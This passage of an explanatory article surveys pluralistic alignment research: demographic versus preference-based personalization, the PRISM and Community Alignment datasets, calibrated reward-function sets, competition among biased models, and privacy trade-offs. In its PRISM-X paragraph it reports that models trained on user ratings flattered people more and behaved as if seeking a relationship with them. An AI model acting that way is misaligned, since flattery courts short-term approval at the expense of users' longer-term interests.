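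The fixed set of answers is a bigger restriction for a chatbot, which can write any number of answers to any number of prompts. The theorem treats each prompt as a separate problem, but a developer cannot collect millions of comparisons for each one. A model would have to apply what it learned on some prompts to others, and neither the theorem nor the experiments cover that. The worst-group methods have weaker guarantees for overlapping groups, but researchers have used them to train language models.

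*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that a developer who allocates a limited feedback budget to maximise average utility can leave one group's requirements unmet, even when the same budget could have met every group's. A developer might hope to save data by asking more people from small groups, but GLHF's theorem assumes that feedback comes from a random sample of the people the system will serve. If a developer asks more members of one group, they will also be overrepresented in every group that overlaps with it, so the algorithm would need a correction for this.

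The system must also know a user's groups whenever it answers. Brodkey and colleagues suggest that chatbots with user accounts could infer them from settings, custom instructions and memories of earlier conversations. These groups help only if membership is related to what people want. In the coin-flip example, if groups are unrelated to preferences, every group has the same split of 17% and 83%, and the comparisons within each group still look like coin flips. Brodkey and colleagues prove that in such cases no algorithm can improve on the worst-case distortion of 2.07 for β = 4, however many groups it uses or how much data it collects.

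## Whether demographic labels capture what users want

Tailoring answers by group works only if group membership predicts what people want, and the easiest groups for a developer to name are demographic ones. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected the best-known data on this question in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of about 300 each from the UK and the US that roughly matched the census. Participants answered a survey about their background and how they wanted AI to behave, then held about six conversations each with language models on topics they chose. Up to four of the study's 21 models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

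Demographic traits were related to what people talked about. In regressions of topic on traits, 11% of the coefficients were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Traits were also related to which models people liked. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. But random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts may be noise.

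People who asked the same question still disagreed about the answers. If participants in the US sample chose among four models, even the most popular would be their favourite only 45% of the time. When Kirk and colleagues picked a model using the ratings of 100 white Americans instead of a representative 100, the population as a whole seemed to do slightly better, but non-white Americans did worse.

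These analyses compare groups without measuring how well a person's traits predict their ratings, so they do not show how much of the disagreement demographics explain. Later studies tested individual prediction directly.

### Traits compared with past choices

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans rated texts, for example on how offensive a comment was or how polite an email was. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict the rating each person gave. They gave one version only the text, another the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, and another the text plus an arbitrary ID number, which let it learn from the same person's other ratings.

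For people whose other ratings were in the training data, the traits improved predictions a little and the ID improved them much more. Adding traits to the ID made no substantial difference. For people new to the model, the traits were almost useless. The small gain for people in the training data seems to have come from the model using their traits as a makeshift ID. The gain was largest for people with a unique combination of traits, and there was no consistent gain for people with common combinations.

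In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result on six datasets, including PRISM. They measured how much each kind of information about a person lowered the log loss on that person's remaining ratings. The people in the test were all new to the model, but its prompt could include some of their earlier ratings, which helped significantly on all four larger datasets. A *value profile*, a short description of someone's values that a language model writes from their ratings, kept more than 70% of the benefit.

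Demographics generally improved predictions only slightly, and the gain was not statistically significant. The exception was OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions, where political affiliation counted as a demographic trait and predicted answers well. On PRISM, value profiles carried more information than 20 demographic traits, although 8,000 choices were too few for a firm conclusion.

Past choices may be less valuable in live conversation. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to compare four models without knowing which was which:

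- an ordinary Llama model
- a Llama model whose prompt described the participant, using either demographics alone or demographics plus a summary of their past conversations and ratings
- a model trained on everybody's PRISM ratings together
- a model trained on the same ratings that also learned a separate code for each person.

Participants preferred both specially trained models to the other two. But learning each person's own preferences helped very little beyond training on everyone's, and the richer descriptions did hardly better than demographics alone. One likely reason is that people with different tastes tend to ask different things, so a model can partly adapt to a person's tastes from the prompt alone.

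Users' choices are also an imperfect guide to their needs. The specially trained models flattered people more and behaved more as if they wanted a relationship with them. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in short tests but may suffer from them in the long run.

### Answers that are too alike

Demographics could seem to be weak predictors of what users want because the answers people rated were too similar. Someone who wants religious comfort after a bereavement cannot show it by choosing among four secular replies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), with nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones.

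Preferences varied widely within every country, but the values tested explained little of the difference between countries. So at least one common label, nationality, remained a weak predictor of preferences even when the replies gave people a real choice. The 21 language models in the study varied far less than the people did, and their English replies suited the values of only 41% of participants.

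This matters for any method that learns from comparisons, including those with group guarantees. If all the available replies are secular, a system can meet its guarantee by giving religious users the best of them. Zhang and colleagues found a simple remedy. They asked one model for four replies that represent diverse values, which raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%.

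The Community Alignment dataset, collected with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. The median participant made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, so Community Alignment is better suited to studying individual preferences.

### Where group information helps

Predicting how a group's opinions divide is easier than predicting one member's opinion. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 language models could estimate demographic groups' answers to 92 survey questions. Telling a model which group to imagine did not reliably improve its estimates. The researchers then used real survey answers to learn a correction. For instance, if a model tends to estimate 60% where the true share is 25%, the correction lowers similar estimates on new questions.

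The correction improved the match in 94.8% of the combinations of survey, model and method of asking, and the average improvement across all combinations was 16.3%. One to ten real distributions could be enough to learn it. However, the match got worse for some demographic groups, so a developer would need to check each group separately.

Most of the gain came from the survey data rather than from naming the group. With the best method of asking, the corrected match for the five main models averaged 86.2% when the prompt named a group and 85.1% when it didn't.

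Naming a demographic group can even make a model less accurate about that group. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models on three of the five rating tasks that Orlikowski and colleagues used. Without a demographic profile, the models best matched white, college-educated raters. Adding a profile moved their predictions towards the ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. This effect was strongest for offensiveness.

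In one example, four men and four women rated a Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies. Both groups had the same average rating, but the men chose the middle of the scale while the women's ratings ranged from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". When the prompt described a woman, Llama 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%, although only two of the four women had chosen it.

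The evidence is better for groups that share values. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted people by value profile, two clusters kept 51% of the usable information on OpinionQA and 60% on a dataset about toxic chatbot replies. The OpinionQA clusters roughly separated liberals from conservatives, while the toxicity clusters cut across every demographic category. *CommunityBench* (2026) also argues for working at a level between whole populations and individuals, and reports that it helps to model people as members of several communities at once, which is close to the idea of overlapping groups.

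The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions while IDs made them worse. Labels can also show which groups are served poorly, even when they predict individuals badly. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found that language models better represent the opinions of Europeans with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. The widest gap was between religious denominations, with Protestants represented much better than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians.

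Multi-group methods don't have to use demographic groups. Suppose 55% of men prefer blunt answers and 55% of women prefer gentle ones. Giving each sex its majority's choice meets the guarantee for both sexes but suits only 55% of people. Suppose the developer instead groups users by whether they mostly chose the blunter or the gentler answer in earlier comparisons, and 80% of each group still prefers that kind of answer. Giving each group its majority's choice then meets the same kind of guarantee and suits 80% of people.

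### Reward functions that split as people do

Some researchers try to represent disagreement without naming any groups. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They replace the single scoring function of standard training with a set of *reward functions*, each of which scores every answer to every prompt. The functions have weights that add up to 1. For a prompt x and two answers a and b,

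predicted share preferring a = total weight of the functions that score a above b.

The set is *pairwise calibrated* with error ε if

E[ ( predicted share − true share )² ] ≤ ε,

where the average is over prompts and pairs of answers. If 70% of people prefer a to b, functions with about 70% of the weight should also score a higher. The developer trains a separate language model on each function.

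Suppose there are three answers, X, Y and Z, and consider two possible populations:

| | Ranking of half the people | Ranking of the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | X, Y, Z | Z, Y, X |
| Population 2 | Y, X, Z | Z, X, Y |

In both populations, people split evenly on every pair of answers. A single reward function has to favour one answer in each pair, so it is always off by 50 percentage points and its error is 0.25. Two equally weighted functions that copy the rankings in the first row have an error of zero for population 1.

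The two functions also have an error of zero for population 2, even though they are badly wrong about what its people want. Half of them like Y best and X is nobody's favourite, but language models trained on the functions would favour X and Z. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise shares cannot identify the true mix of preferences, and aim only for some set that matches the shares. Linking several choices by the same person would distinguish the two populations in this example, but their method is designed to work without knowing who made which choice.

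A small set of reward functions can be enough. Suppose we copy the reward functions of k people drawn at random, then compare the share of those functions that prefer one response to another with the share of all people who do. The squared gap between the two shares is at most 1/(4k) on average, so some set of 25 functions has a root-mean-square gap of 10 percentage points or less, however many prompts there are. Finding a good set is harder, because nobody can observe a person's whole reward function. Even for one prompt, and with the exact share for every pair of responses, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP.

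Halpern and colleagues therefore use a heuristic that starts with one reward model and adds others, training each new model on the set's remaining errors in predicting the observed shares and giving it a suitable weight. The resulting sets had lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function. The method works best when several people judge the same pair, but even then the shares are noisy. With ten people and an even split, the observed share typically differs from the true one by about 16 percentage points.

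A calibrated set could include a function that most people would find extreme. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population, with a limited loss of calibration, but the limit can be loose. Suppose a set has a typical gap of 1 point, and the most widely acceptable function disagrees with people 10% of the time. Under their bound, removing every function that disagrees more than 56% of the time could raise the typical gap to 26 points. It might also remove the views of a small minority with unusual needs, the people group guarantees are supposed to protect.

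The developer must still decide how to use the set. The system can show users several answers, combine them into one, let each user choose a viewpoint, or pick a model at random according to the weights. Random choice preserves minority views but often gives them to users who don't share them. If 80% of users want a blunt answer and 20% a gentle one, random choice suits 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them, compared with 80% if everyone got the blunt answer.

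### Competition between misaligned models

Another way to do without groups is to let users draw on several companies' models. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults models from rival drug companies. Suppose each of two companies has a model that overvalues only its own drug, by 0.3. The average of the two models' values then overstates both drugs by 0.15, so the comparison between them is still correct.

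In general, write u for the user's utility and U_i for the utility that provider i pursues. Their condition is that, for some non-negative weights w_i that add up to at most 1 and some constant c,

| w_1 · U_1 + w_2 · U_2 + … + c − u | ≤ ε

for every action the user might take and every state of the world. No single provider has to share the user's goals, but their biases have to cancel. If the best treatment is exercise and no company sells it, the average still favours the drugs by 0.15.

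Suppose the user tries every model and adopts the most useful one, but even that one is clearly worse than a perfectly aligned model. Switching to the aligned model would raise the user's utility and, because that utility is roughly a weighted sum of the providers' utilities, would also benefit at least one provider. That provider would therefore gain by offering the aligned model, which the user would adopt. So when competition reaches the point where no provider can gain by changing its model, the user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned one. Collina and colleagues prove similar results for users who consult all the models before each decision, under extra assumptions about what users can learn from the conversations.

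They also tested whether biases cancel in practice. On survey data, weighted mixtures of language models' opinions matched people's answers more closely than any single model did, across a wide range of questions. A single model counts as a mixture, so the mixtures could not have done worse, but the improvement was substantial.

The theory covers one user with one utility function. With many users, the condition has to hold separately for each, and a provider that offers everybody the same model may lose one user through a change that wins another. The condition is least likely to hold for people whose values no provider represents. Nearly all of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested in English favoured secular values and self-expression, and mixing models that share a bias does not remove it.

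### What the system must know about its users

A multi-group guarantee is more specific than these approaches about who benefits, since it covers every group on the list, but it requires personal information. The groupwise preference algorithm of Brodkey and colleagues needs each user's group memberships both in training and whenever it answers, whereas Halpern and colleagues can train their reward functions on anonymous choices.

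A user's combination of group memberships can identify them even if every group is large. Twenty yes/no groups allow about a million combinations, so a user's combination may be nearly unique. In Orlikowski and colleagues' data, four ordinary traits served as a makeshift ID and often singled out one person among a few hundred.

Inferring users' demographic groups from their conversations adds the risk of guessing wrong, and users may mind a correct guess about their religion or health even more. PRISM-X participants viewed systems that ask for preferences more favourably than systems that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

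Using past choices instead of demographics still raises a privacy problem, because choices reveal values. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that people may not want their values exposed, and suggest letting users write or edit their own value profiles. They add that this may be fairer than using demographics, since people can choose many of their values but not their country of birth.

A developer could train on anonymous choices, let users say what they want, and record demographics only for volunteers who help to check the results. This would keep most personal data out of the system, but users who say nothing would get a default that may suit them badly. If the check found that the model served a group badly, fixing this might require a way to recognise the group's members, which would bring back the privacy problem.
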